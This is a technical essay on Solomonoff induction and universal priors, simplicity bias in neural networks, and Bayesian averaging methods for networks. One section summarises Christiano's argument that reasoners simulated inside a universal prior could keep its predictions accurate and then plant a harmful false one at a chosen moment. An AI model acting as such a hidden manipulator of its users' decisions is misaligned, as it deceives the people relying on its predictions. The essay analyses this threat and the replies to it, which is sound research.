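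Suppose that machine $V$ can run any program written for machine $U$ once it has read a translator of $c$ bits. Random input to $V$ begins with the translator with probability $2^{-c}$, and from then on $V$ behaves exactly like $U$. The universal prior on $V$ therefore gives every string at least $2^{-c}$ times the probability that the prior on $U$ gives it. If $U$ has a translator of $c'$ bits for $V$'s programs, the same reasoning works in reverse:

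$$2^{-c}\,M_U(x) \;\le\; M_V(x) \;\le\; 2^{c'}\,M_U(x)$$

This is the *invariance theorem* for universal priors. The length of the translators doesn't depend on the string, so they hardly affect a Kolmogorov complexity of a billion bits. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine and state probabilities only up to a constant factor.

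Someone who wants the probability of one answer can't ignore the choice of machine. With 100-bit translators, the weight of a hypothesis can differ between two machines by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. If switching machines raises one hypothesis's weight by that factor and lowers its rival's by the same factor, the odds between them change by a factor of $2^{200}$.

A few bits can reverse an answer. When the training text contained an almanac, the programs that copied the clergyman's birth year from it were 5 bits shorter than those that generated a year independently, so 1848 had a probability of 97%. On a machine where copying takes 10 more bits, the probability falls to about 5%.

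Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme case. An ordinary universal machine gives a string of a million coin tosses a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Müller defines another machine that prints this string if its first input bit is 0 and otherwise passes the rest of the input to the ordinary machine. The new machine is also universal, yet it gives the string a probability above one half. It needs only one extra bit to run the ordinary machine's programs, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it.

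### The long run and the next answer

Enough evidence outweighs any fixed factor in the prior. If one hypothesis gives each new bit a probability of 1 and its rival gives it 1/2, every bit doubles the odds in favor of the first, so a hundred bits cancel prior odds of $2^{100}$ to 1 against it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that changing the machine adds only a constant to the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence. If a program that translates between the machines is 100 bits long, a limit of 1,000 errors might become 1,100.

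David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two Bayesians agree about which events have probability zero, each assigns probability 1 to their predictions converging as they see the same evidence. The invariance theorem ensures that any two universal priors meet this condition, so the effect of the choice of machine on predictions eventually fades. Probability 1 allows exceptions, though, and Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of universal priors there are sequences on which the predictions never converge.

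None of this helps to choose between hypotheses that fit all the evidence so far but disagree about the next observation. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word *grue* for things that are green if someone has already observed them and blue if not. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the next one can't be both. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, by Sven Neth, applies the puzzle to universal machines. On a "natural" machine, the shortest program that prints 0s forever is shorter than any that prints ten 0s and then 1s. On a "gruesome" machine, the reverse is true, and its prior may favour a 1 after ten 0s. An eleventh 0 would refute the gruesome program, but on some other machine the favoured switch comes after a thousand 0s, or a billion.

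Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, acknowledge that for strings of any fixed length, a suitable universal machine can distribute the probability in any way. Long-run agreement offers some reassurance to a forecaster who will make predictions every day for decades, but it doesn't help the historian, who has only one question about one clergyman.

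### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to find weights for the machines. His idea was that contrived machines are hard to imitate, as in the coin-toss example, where imitation takes a single bit in one direction and a million in the other. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it treats the rest of its input in some particular way, so it now behaves like a possibly different machine. Repeating this with more random bits, and always staying among universal machines, gives a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights, and averaging the priors by these weights would give a single prior that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

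Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. He constructed an endless chain of machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the chain. The walk can therefore enter the chain and never leave. He compares the chain to a computer virus that keeps making slightly altered copies of itself.

A symmetry argument gives the same result. We can rename any machine's outputs using a computable scheme, such as swapping two strings. The renamed machine imitates other machines as easily as the original does and is just as hard to imitate, so it must have the same weight. There are infinitely many such schemes, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will meet this obstacle, because the mathematics can't determine which string describes which thing in the world. That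 seems right for any attempt that uses mathematics alone.

Other proposals use an outside standard to choose the machine. Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), show that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a code for describing simpler machines, which they think is easier to defend as natural. Hutter had also suggested accepting only machines with a short translator to or from some reference machine, but he and Leike later conceded that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the universe as the reference machine and measures the complexity of a message by the volume of the smallest physical device that can compute it.

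The same paper reports that Solomonoff once found an objective machine and rejected it because it contained no prior information. He considered subjectivity a necessary part of the theory. On his view, someone who knows a lot about parish registers should use a machine on which facts about them have short descriptions.

### When the predictor also has to act

A bad choice of machine does much more harm to an agent than to a predictor. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. They construct a "dogmatic" prior that can make AIXI follow almost any rule, such as always pressing the left-hand button.

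The prior gives a large weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent obeys the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, this world has a weight of 0.91, and an ordinary universal prior has the other 0.09. If the agent breaks the rule by pressing the right-hand button, its expected reward is at most 0.09, so it will keep pressing the left-hand button whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. While the agent obeys, the punishing world makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary prior, so no evidence ever counts against it. The machine behind this prior needs only about four extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, so it isn't exotic when judged by the length of its translator.

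A predictor can't get trapped like this, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. A historian who wrongly believes an archive is worthless will never visit it, so she won't discover her mistake unless the contents are sent to her anyway. Leike and Hutter say that the invariance theorem still protects prediction. Their result, that no such theorem can exist for AIXI, therefore doesn't refute Solomonoff induction as a method of prediction.

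### Neth's dilemma

Neth's objection concerns prediction. Advocates of Solomonoff induction have standard replies to two complaints. They answer the complaint that the prior depends on the machine by saying that all universal priors converge, and the complaint that nobody can compute the prior by saying that computers can approximate it. Neth argues that the second reply undermines the first.

Putnam's diagonal argument shows that every computable probability rule gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply. For example, one rule might always give the next bit a 50% chance of being 0, while another always gives it a 100% chance. Their predictions never get closer, even if every bit is 0. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one prior gives positive probability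 to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two priors moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

Advocates could accept only approximations that agree about what is impossible. But each of these would still exclude some computable sequence in advance, and Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid such assumptions. Advocates could also say that their real probabilities are the uncomputable ones and the approximations are only a tool for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical being can have an uncomputable prior in any meaningful sense.

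The dilemma defeats the claim that an approximation is objective, but some weaker guarantees still hold. Two averages that give positive weight to every hypothesis on the same list agree about what is impossible, however different the weights, so their predictions converge. Lasting disagreement requires different lists. Even then, an average with enough extra time and memory can run the other's programs through a translator. Its total log loss will exceed that of any program on the other list by at most the combined length of that program and the translator. Like the other guarantees, this one covers only the total loss.

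### What the preference for short programs contributes

Sterkenburg also asks what anyone gains from treating the universal prior as a "gold standard", a phrase Solomonoff used in 1997. Someone who wants to approximate it must first pick one of infinitely many universal priors. Arguing for one machine over another means arguing for particular assumptions about the data, and the theory doesn't rank the machines. Without such an argument, Sterkenburg thinks, the advice to approximate the universal prior amounts to little more than "include as many hypotheses as possible".

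He also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. The universal prior favours short programs because its definition uses tosses of a fair coin as the machine's input. Suppose the coin lands 1 nine times in ten. A ten-bit program of all 1s then has a weight of 0.35, and a ten-bit program of all 0s has a weight of one in ten billion, so length no longer determines weight. Yet across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin produces the same collection of priors as the fair one, so the preference for short programs is only one way to describe these priors.

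Which outcomes count as simple depends on the code used to describe them. For any probability distribution, someone can design a code that describes an outcome of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so every prior gives higher probability to outcomes with shorter descriptions in the code designed for it.

### No free lunch

A reasoner still needs some preference, because a reasoner without one learns nothing. Several *no-free-lunch theorems* make this precise. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. Suppose a reasoner learns that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three facts, and exactly one nineteenth of them send 0 to any given number. If she started with a uniform prior over all the functions, she would give each possible answer for 0 a probability of 1/19,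 the same as before she saw any data.

Most people would guess that each number goes to itself. But the rule

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

A rule that uses mod 19 (the remainder after division by 19) fits the three facts equally well, and sends 0 to 9. People reject it because it looks made up to fit the data, and that judgement is a prior.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the past success of simple rules cannot by itself justify expecting them to succeed again, because that inference also depends on a prior. If each complete learning problem counts as one data point, a reasoner who starts with a uniform prior over series of problems learns nothing about the next problem from any number of earlier ones. They make the same point with a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function. On each of three days, a creature dies if its function gives the wrong answer. If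 all functions were equally common at the start, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day. Evolution can therefore improve a population's predictions on new days only if the original variation already favoured some functions.

Their own proposal is to replace absolute simplicity with *accessibility*. The reasoner's machine can look up everything she already has, such as her books, her software and the internet. A hypothesis counts as short if a short program can build it from these. In this language "the text of *Hamlet*" takes a few bytes, since she only has to say where to find the play. Let $q$ be all this background information, $p$ the code of some rival predictor, and $L$ the total log loss on data $x$. Then

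$$L(M^q, x) - L(\text{rival}, x) \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + \text{constant}$$

Here $M^q$ is the universal prior on a machine that can read $q$, and $M^{p,q}$ is the prior on a machine that can also read the rival's code. The logarithm is the number of bits that reading the rival's code would save. So a rival can outperform the reasoner by a large margin only if its code contains information about the data that the reasoner lacked, for example if someone had written next year's football results into it.

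This improves on the older bound, which grows with the length of the rival's program. If that program contains a million irrelevant random bits, it is very long, but reading those bits saves almost nothing, so the new bound stays small.

The proposal answers the complaint about gruesome machines reasonably well, because nobody's library is written in a gruesome language. It does so by giving up a single prior for everyone. Two people with different libraries have different priors, as subjective Bayesians have always said. Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative will do much better in total than $M^q$, not that $M^q$ will predict accurately. Their analysis also leaves out limits on computing time, so Sterkenburg can still ask which approximation anyone should use.

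### Reasoners inside the programs

In 2016 Paul Christiano raised a stranger difficulty in the essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?* Solomonoff induction puts no limit on running time, so its hypotheses include short programs that simulate entire universes with simple laws. Some of these universes might contain intelligent beings who work out that reasoners elsewhere make decisions with a universal prior, and who want to influence those decisions. They would write predictions of the reasoners' data where a short program could read and output them. They would keep the predictions accurate until a false one served their purposes.

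This matters only if such programs have more weight than the ordinary explanation of the data. The ordinary explanation has to specify the laws of the user's universe and then where in it the data come from, perhaps one camera on one planet. The beings can choose an output location that is easy to describe and concentrate on data that somebody uses for important decisions. Nobody knows the real lengths, but in an invented example where the ordinary explanation took 200 bits and theirs took 150, theirs would have $2^{50}$ times the weight.

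One reply is that the beings must guess which universes contain such users, and dividing their output among many targets takes extra bits, which may cancel their advantage. Another is that real computers have limited time. The speed prior and similar rules give almost no weight to a program that simulates billions of years before its first prediction, although smaller programs that reason towards a goal might remain. A user can also make the ordinary explanation shorter by giving the machine a description of her own world, as Ebtekar and colleagues propose.

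Solomonoff's error bound offers only partial protection, because the beings may need just one serious error at a well-chosen moment. Christiano's argument is therefore a reasonable warning about the uncomputable ideal, but it is much weaker against approximations with strict time limits.

### The prior in a network's random weights

Neural networks may already have a usable bias toward simple functions. A network's weights determine which function it computes, so drawing the weights at random gives each function some probability. These probabilities form a prior over functions.

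Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis measured this prior in 2019 with small networks that read seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. If all were equally likely, the functions in ten billion random draws would almost certainly all be different. In the experiment, some functions came up repeatedly.

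To measure complexity, the researchers wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and applied a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which many file compressors use. It breaks a string into pieces and counts how many are new. A function that copies its first input gives 64 0s followed by 64 1s, which takes few pieces, while a string of coin tosses takes many. Writing $\tilde K(f)$ for this measure, they found that the probability of a function $f$ stayed below a limit of the form

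$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ don't depend on $f$. Because this is an upper limit, a complex function can't be common, but a simple one can still be rare.

Chris Mingard, Henry Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis continued this work in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). As Sterkenburg reports, they found that the probability of a function roughly follows $2^{-\tilde K(f)}$, and that it hardly changes when the weights come from a different distribution. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the probability of each one has to halve to prevent complex functions from dominating. When Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions, by using a different type of artificial neuron and drawing larger weights, the networks were worse at learning simple functions from examples.

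However, training doesn't draw weights at random. It changes them step by step to reduce the loss, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard et al., 2021) compared the share of training runs that ended with a given function to that function's Bayesian posterior probability, meaning its share among random networks that fit the training data. The two were strongly correlated over several image and text datasets, and the details of the training method mattered less. The paper could only approximate the posterior, and its networks were much smaller than a modern language model, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive for the models people use.

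### Volume in place of length

Random weights might favour simple functions because more settings of the weights produce them. Suppose a computer reads programs of exactly 1,000 bits, and one function needs only the first 300. The other 700 bits can be anything, so $2^{700}$ of the $2^{1000}$ programs compute this function, which is a share of $2^{-300}$. A uniform prior over long programs therefore gives functions the same probabilities as a prior that favours short programs.

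Something similar happens in a network when many weights have no effect on the output. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and others that functions a much narrower network could compute take up a disproportionately large part of a wide network's weight space.

The inequality for Bayesian averages turns this volume into a number of bits. Take a uniform prior over some region of possible weights, and choose one setting $w$ that predicts well. Let $v$ be the fraction of the region in which the log loss on any possible question stays within $\varepsilon$ bits of the loss of $w$. These settings alone contribute enough to the average to ensure that, over $n$ questions,

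$$L(\text{average}) \;\le\; L(w) + n\varepsilon + \log_2 \frac{1}{v}$$

The last term takes the place of program length. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, of which 900 make no difference and the other 100 must each lie within a range covering 1/1,024 of the possible values. Then $v$ is $2^{-1000}$, and the term is 1,000 bits. If all 1,000 weights had to be that precise, it would be 10,000 bits.

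*Singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how a volume of this kind shrinks as the tolerance gets smaller. The theory usually uses the average error on questions from the same source as the training data. The inequality above requires a small difference on every possible question, which makes $v$ smaller and the bound looser, but the result also covers questions from a different source.

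For this measure to match program length on a universal machine, networks must translate into programs and programs into networks. The first direction is fairly safe, because a computer can simulate any network. The second requires every short program to correspond to a large volume of weights. That is surely false for some architectures, because the inequality also holds for a family of polynomials, and polynomials can't run programs. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the requirement remains a conjecture.

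### Do networks approximate the universal prior?

Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that no-free-lunch theorems matter little in practice, because real datasets tend to have low complexity and neural networks are biased toward it. They found, for example, that even language models with random weights tend to give higher probability to simpler sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues agree with the observation but ask what the complexity is relative to, and why anyone should expect the match between data and networks to continue.

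Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of Goldblum's co-authors, argued in 2025 that the success of large networks is less mysterious than many researchers think. A model can allow a huge range of hypotheses as long as it has a soft preference for simple ones. He relies on a kind of bound that needs no special theory of networks. If a prior fixed in advance gives a trained model $h$ the weight $P(h)$, and the training data are $n$ independent examples from one source, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

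$$\text{true error rate} \;\le\; \text{training error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

If the model compresses to 100,000 bits and there are ten million examples, the last term is about 6 percentage points. The bound holds for any code chosen before anyone sees the data, so it doesn't favour the universal prior over other priors. It also covers only the average error on new examples from the same source.

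In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) propose that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction more closely than any other existing method of prediction, and that this may apply both to their training and to how they continue a text. As evidence, they cite proofs that transformers can in principle imitate any computer program. But these proofs rely on carefully chosen weights, and don't show that random weights or training favour short programs.

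Young and Witbrock also report evidence against their own hypothesis. In experiments by Grégoire Delétang and others, transformers did best on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, and did worse as the tasks required more. Transformers trained on the output of random programs often did badly on sequences longer than those in training, although the way the network encoded positions may have caused this. Young and Witbrock therefore offer a weaker hypothesis, that transformers average over simpler devices with limited memory. This fits the evidence better, but context tree weighting also averages over simple rules, and Solomonoff's theory isn't needed to explain why it works.

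Sterkenburg accepts that the experiments on random weights are interesting but objects to the step from them to Solomonoff induction. The experiments show that a network's prior resembles that of a particular compressor. Kolmogorov complexity has no single true value, because it depends on the choice of machine, though Mingard and colleagues call their measure a stand-in for the true one. For 128-bit strings that choice is decisive, since a 100-bit translator between machines could rearrange almost the entire ranking. Sterkenburg thinks the useful question is which kinds of data suit a network's prior.

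The parity function gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A one-line program can compute it for any number of inputs, but standard neural networks have great difficulty learning it from examples when there are many inputs. These networks tend to favour functions that are less sensitive to their inputs, and changing any single input to parity changes the output.

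## Averaging over the weights of a neural network

Random weights give a network a prior over functions. Updating that prior on the training data gives a Bayesian prediction, which is an average over all settings of the weights. If $w$ is a complete setting of the weights, $D$ the training data and $x$ a new question, the predictive distribution is

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

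Each setting $w$ of the network's weights is a hypothesis, because a network with fixed weights assigns a probability to every possible answer. The posterior density of $w$ given the data $D$ is $p(w \mid D)$.

Ordinary training keeps one setting of the weights. The negative logarithm of the posterior equals, up to a constant, the total log loss on the training data plus a term for the prior. With a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, that term is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Many developers already add such a penalty, called *weight decay*, to keep the weights small. Training with weight decay is therefore a search for the single most probable setting. This is much like forecasting 5/32 for the coin that landed heads 5 times in 32, instead of 6/34, the average over all biases. The difference was small for the coin, but a large network has many settings that fit the training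 data almost equally well, and they can disagree sharply about a new question.

### Why the average is hard to compute

A computer could approximate the integral for the coin by trying a hundred biases. For a network with 1,000 weights, trying just ten values for each weight would require $10^{1000}$ settings, and even a small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights. Drawing settings at random from the prior doesn't help, because almost none of them fit the data.

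The posterior also has many separate peaks, or *modes*. Suppose a network has a layer of 10 hidden units. Swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves every prediction the same. The units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so each good setting of the weights has that many equivalent copies. Averaging over one copy gives the same predictions as averaging over all of them, so missing the others does no harm. But the network halfway between two copies usually predicts badly, so no single bell curve can cover several peaks. Other peaks correspond to networks that make different predictions, and a method that explores only one peak misses them.

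Each likelihood also takes a lot of computation. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, and the exact posterior density of one setting of the weights depends on all of them. Ordinary training estimates the slope of the loss from a batch of perhaps 128 images, so it can make about 390 updates in the time one exact calculation takes.

The prior raises a different problem. Most researchers use independent bell curves centred on zero because they are convenient, not because of the functions they favour. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew weights for ResNet-20, a common image network, from this prior. A typical draw put most of its probability on the same few classes whatever the image showed, which is an implausible starting belief about photographs.

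### Sampling by simulated motion

Most practical methods replace the integral with an average over a modest number of sampled networks:

$$P(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} P(y \mid x, w_s)$$

This works if each region of settings turns up as often as the posterior says it should. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which Radford Neal applied to neural networks in the 1990s, achieves this by treating the weights as the position of a particle. The height of the ground under the particle is minus the logarithm of the posterior, so good settings lie in valleys. Each round goes as follows:

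1. The algorithm gives the particle a push in a random direction.
2. It follows the particle's motion in many small steps, calculating the slope of the ground at each one from the full training set.
3. It accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that exactly corrects for the errors of moving in steps. After a rejection, the particle stays where it began.
4. It records the position and starts again.

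As the number of rounds grows, the average over the recorded networks approaches the exact average. But nobody can confirm that a run has been long enough, because most of the posterior probability might lie in a region the particle has never reached.

Stochastic-gradient methods reduce computation by estimating the slope from a small batch of data and leaving out the third step. Wenzel and colleagues show that their version is stochastic gradient descent with added random noise. The shortcuts introduce some bias, which shrinks as the step size decreases.

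### Fitting a bell curve

The *Laplace approximation*, which David MacKay applied to networks in 1992, starts from a trained network. It measures how sharply the posterior falls from its peak in each direction, then replaces the posterior with the bell curve that has the same peak and curvature.

For the coin, after 5 heads in 32 tosses, the peak is at 0.156 and the curvature gives a standard deviation of 0.064, which is almost exactly right. But a bell curve is symmetrical and the true posterior is not, so the approximation predicts heads with probability 0.156 instead of 0.176. It also assigns nearly 1% of its probability to biases below zero, which are impossible. In a network, the approximation also leaves out every peak except the one where training stopped. The curvature is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, so in practice researchers have to simplify it heavily.

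*Variational inference* also fits a simple distribution $q$, but it chooses the shape by optimisation. In the usual "mean-field" version, every weight has its own bell curve, independent of the others. Training adjusts all the means and widths to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log P(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term rewards settings that fit the data, and the second, the relative entropy between $q$ and the prior $p$, penalizes moving away from the prior. Maximizing this objective brings $q$ as close to the posterior, in relative entropy, as its family allows.

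Independent curves can't express a trade-off between weights. Suppose again that a prediction is the weighted sum of two inputs that were always equal in training, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Textbooks warn that the mean-field approximation is overconfident in such cases, which is true if a new case has unequal inputs. But *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that in linear regression with a standard prior, the approximation is on average underconfident about inputs like those in training.

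Their formula gives the size of the error. Suppose the variance of a prediction is 1 before training, and the exact posterior reduces it to 1/101, or about 0.01, for a familiar input. With two weights, the mean-field variance is 0.02. With 1,024 weights and data that still inform only one direction, it is 0.91, close to its value before training. For an unfamiliar input in the two-weight case, with the two values opposite, the exact variance is still 1, but the mean-field variance is 0.02.

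### Dropout and ensembles

One popular method needs hardly any new mathematics. It uses *dropout*, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on after training, running the same question through the network several times and averaging the answers. They showed that this is a form of variational inference, in which $q$ is a distribution over networks with different units missing. The drawback is that the developer usually fixes the share of missing units in advance. The choice of missing units is then just as random after ten million training examples as after ten, although training can reduce its effect on the predictions.

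A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. In 2017, Balaji Lakshminarayanan and two colleagues proposed averaging the networks' predictions. The networks can land on different peaks of the posterior, while a single bell curve covers only one. But each network represents its peak by a single point, and all networks count equally, regardless of the posterior weight around them. The method fails for a model with one best fit. Ten people who each look for the coin's best-fitting bias will all find 5/32, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that no uncertainty is left.

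A method can be well calibrated on familiar data and still have these gaps. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested six methods, including an ensemble and dropout, on artificial two-class data whose true probabilities they knew. All six were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the four based on neural networks consistently became less certain as test points moved away from the training data, which is when a user most needs a warning. The researchers used only three datasets and caution against generalising from the results.

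### Sharper than Bayes

If the Bayesian average is ideal, better approximations to it should predict better. Wenzel and colleagues found something else. They modified the posterior with a *temperature* $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(P(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. At $T = 1/10$ it counts every training example ten times and raises the prior to the tenth power, so the weight concentrates around the best settings. For the coin with 5 heads in 32 tosses, this lowers the predicted probability of heads from 0.176 to 0.158, close to the best single fit.

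The researchers trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a stochastic-gradient sampler for 1,500 passes through the data and averaged 27 sampled networks. They also used a smaller text network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, averaging 7 samples. At $T = 1$, both averages predicted worse than a single network from ordinary training. For the images, results improved greatly once $T$ was below 1/10 and stayed good down to 1/10,000. For the reviews, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering $T$ also improved the Brier score and calibration. Researchers call the improvement at temperatures below 1 the *cold posterior effect*.

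This result was awkward for the field, because Bayes' rule allows only $T = 1$. Grünwald and van Ommen had found in 2017 that slower updating helps when all the hypotheses are wrong, but these networks seemed to need faster updating. Wenzel and colleagues noticed that many earlier papers had also sharpened their posteriors, in at least two cases by mistake. They asked why anyone should work on approximating the posterior more accurately if the true posterior predicts badly.

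They then looked for a cause. On small artificial problems, where the prior was correct by construction, their sampler closely matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and $T = 1$ was best. Changing the batch size or the width of the bell-shaped prior didn't remove the effect, and they estimated that an infinite number of samples wouldn't either. The effect grew with the depth and width of the network. They suspected that the prior was responsible but couldn't prove it.

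### Sixty million passes through the data

Results from a sampler that takes shortcuts can't establish what the exact posterior would predict. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, therefore ran full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on nearly the same networks, using the whole training set for every step. They used 512 of Google's specialised processors. On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps. They did three separate runs, or *chains*, discarded the first 50 samples from each, and kept 720 in total. This took more than 60 million passes through the training data, enough to train about 300,000 ordinary networks at the 200 passes Wenzel and colleagues had used for theirs.

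The table compares the resulting average with methods that need less computation. "Agreement" is the share of ordinary test images for which a method's top prediction matches that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo itself, the agreement figure compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
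| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Simple stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

On ordinary images, the near-exact average at $T = 1$ was clearly better than a single network and slightly better than the ensemble. On film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures tested. The choice of prior mattered little, since averaging with bell-curve priors of various widths always beat ordinary training. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that with a wide prior almost every sampled network may be overconfident, but their average can be well calibrated because the networks disagree. For some test images, some sampled networks gave the correct class a probability near 0 and others gave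 it a probability near 1.

Developers usually also train image networks on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the pictures, which is called *data augmentation*. Izmailov and colleagues left it out for every method in these experiments because it has no clear interpretation as a likelihood. With augmentation, the ordinary network of Wenzel and colleagues got 92.2% of the images right, more than any method in the table. The study is therefore good evidence that averaging improves on a single network under equal conditions, but not that it beats a single network trained with the best standard methods.

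Deep ensembles also came closer to the reference than mean-field inference did, although many researchers had classed only mean-field inference as Bayesian. Whether a method is classed as Bayesian is evidently a poor guide to how well it approximates the average.

When the researchers corrupted the test images in 16 ways, at five levels of severity, the method closest to the ideal was the least accurate in the table. A simple case suggests why. Suppose one pixel is black in every training image. The weights attached to it never affect the training loss, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and each sampled network has random values there. Weight decay would have pushed those weights to zero. If the pixel is bright in a corrupted image, the random weights add noise to the later layers. Lowering the temperature to sharpen the posterior also narrows the prior, which fits with the finding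 that doing so made the Bayesian average much more robust to noise. The failure prompted the paper *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021).

The problem in such a case is the prior, not Bayes' rule. Under the prior, the weights for a dead pixel could be anything, and the average correctly reflects that assumption. Few people who know about photographs believe this, and nobody chose the prior for its effect on functions.

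It is also uncertain how close even this run came to the exact posterior. By a standard check, 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 varied almost as much within single chains as across all of them. But *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the published samples and found that accuracy differed between chains by up to 8% on some corruptions, far more than within a chain. The chains had apparently explored different parts of the posterior.

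### What causes the cold posterior effect

Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect to data augmentation, because it disappeared when they reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues without augmentation. Augmentation partly justifies a sharper posterior, since a flipped copy of a picture carries some extra information that the usual likelihood doesn't count. But Wenzel and colleagues also found the effect on film reviews, where they used no augmentation. For that task, the two studies differed in the sampler and in the prior, whose variance was 1 in one study and 1/40 in the other.

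Laurence Aitchison proposed another explanation, based on how people build datasets. The makers of an image collection often keep only pictures whose labels are clear. Suppose they keep a picture only if three people independently give it the same label. If each person would say "cat" with probability 0.9, all three do so with probability $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. The correct likelihood is then the cube of the usual one, which amounts to a temperature of 1/3 for the data. Other researchers, including Wenzel and colleagues, blame the prior.

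Odgers and colleagues add a cause that operates even when the likelihood and prior are correct and the data is not augmented. Mean-field inference exaggerates the variance for familiar inputs, and a lower temperature can correct this. In the example with 1,024 weights, multiplying the variance by 0.011 gives the correct value. For unfamiliar inputs the best temperature is higher, and often above 1. They confirmed this pattern on several real regression datasets. Their proofs cover only linear regression. For neural networks they offer only a small demonstration, in which a wider network was less certain than a narrow one about the same data.

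Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the effect is unlikely to have a single cause. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that the effect depends on the type of network and that augmentation doesn't explain every case. *Priors Matter* (2025) found the effect in programs that learn simple video games by trial and error, where scores were higher at lower temperatures. It also cites a proof that, under certain conditions, temperature stops affecting predictions once there is enough data. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) studies variational networks with linear units.

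The question Wenzel and colleagues asked now has a partial answer. A sharpened posterior may predict better because the approximation is crude, the likelihood is incomplete or the prior is poor, so its better predictions don't show that averaging is a mistake. But they do mean that a developer can't assume $T = 1$ is correct just because Bayes' rule prescribes it for a correct model.

### Scoring several answers at once

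Checking every new method against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would take too much computation, and methods with similar scores on single questions can still differ greatly. Ian Osband and colleagues built *The Neural Testbed* (2021) to compare methods by their joint predictions. A network with random weights generates questions and labels, so the researchers know the true probabilities. Each method trains on some of the examples, then assigns a joint probability to a set of new labels. The score is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the method's predictions.

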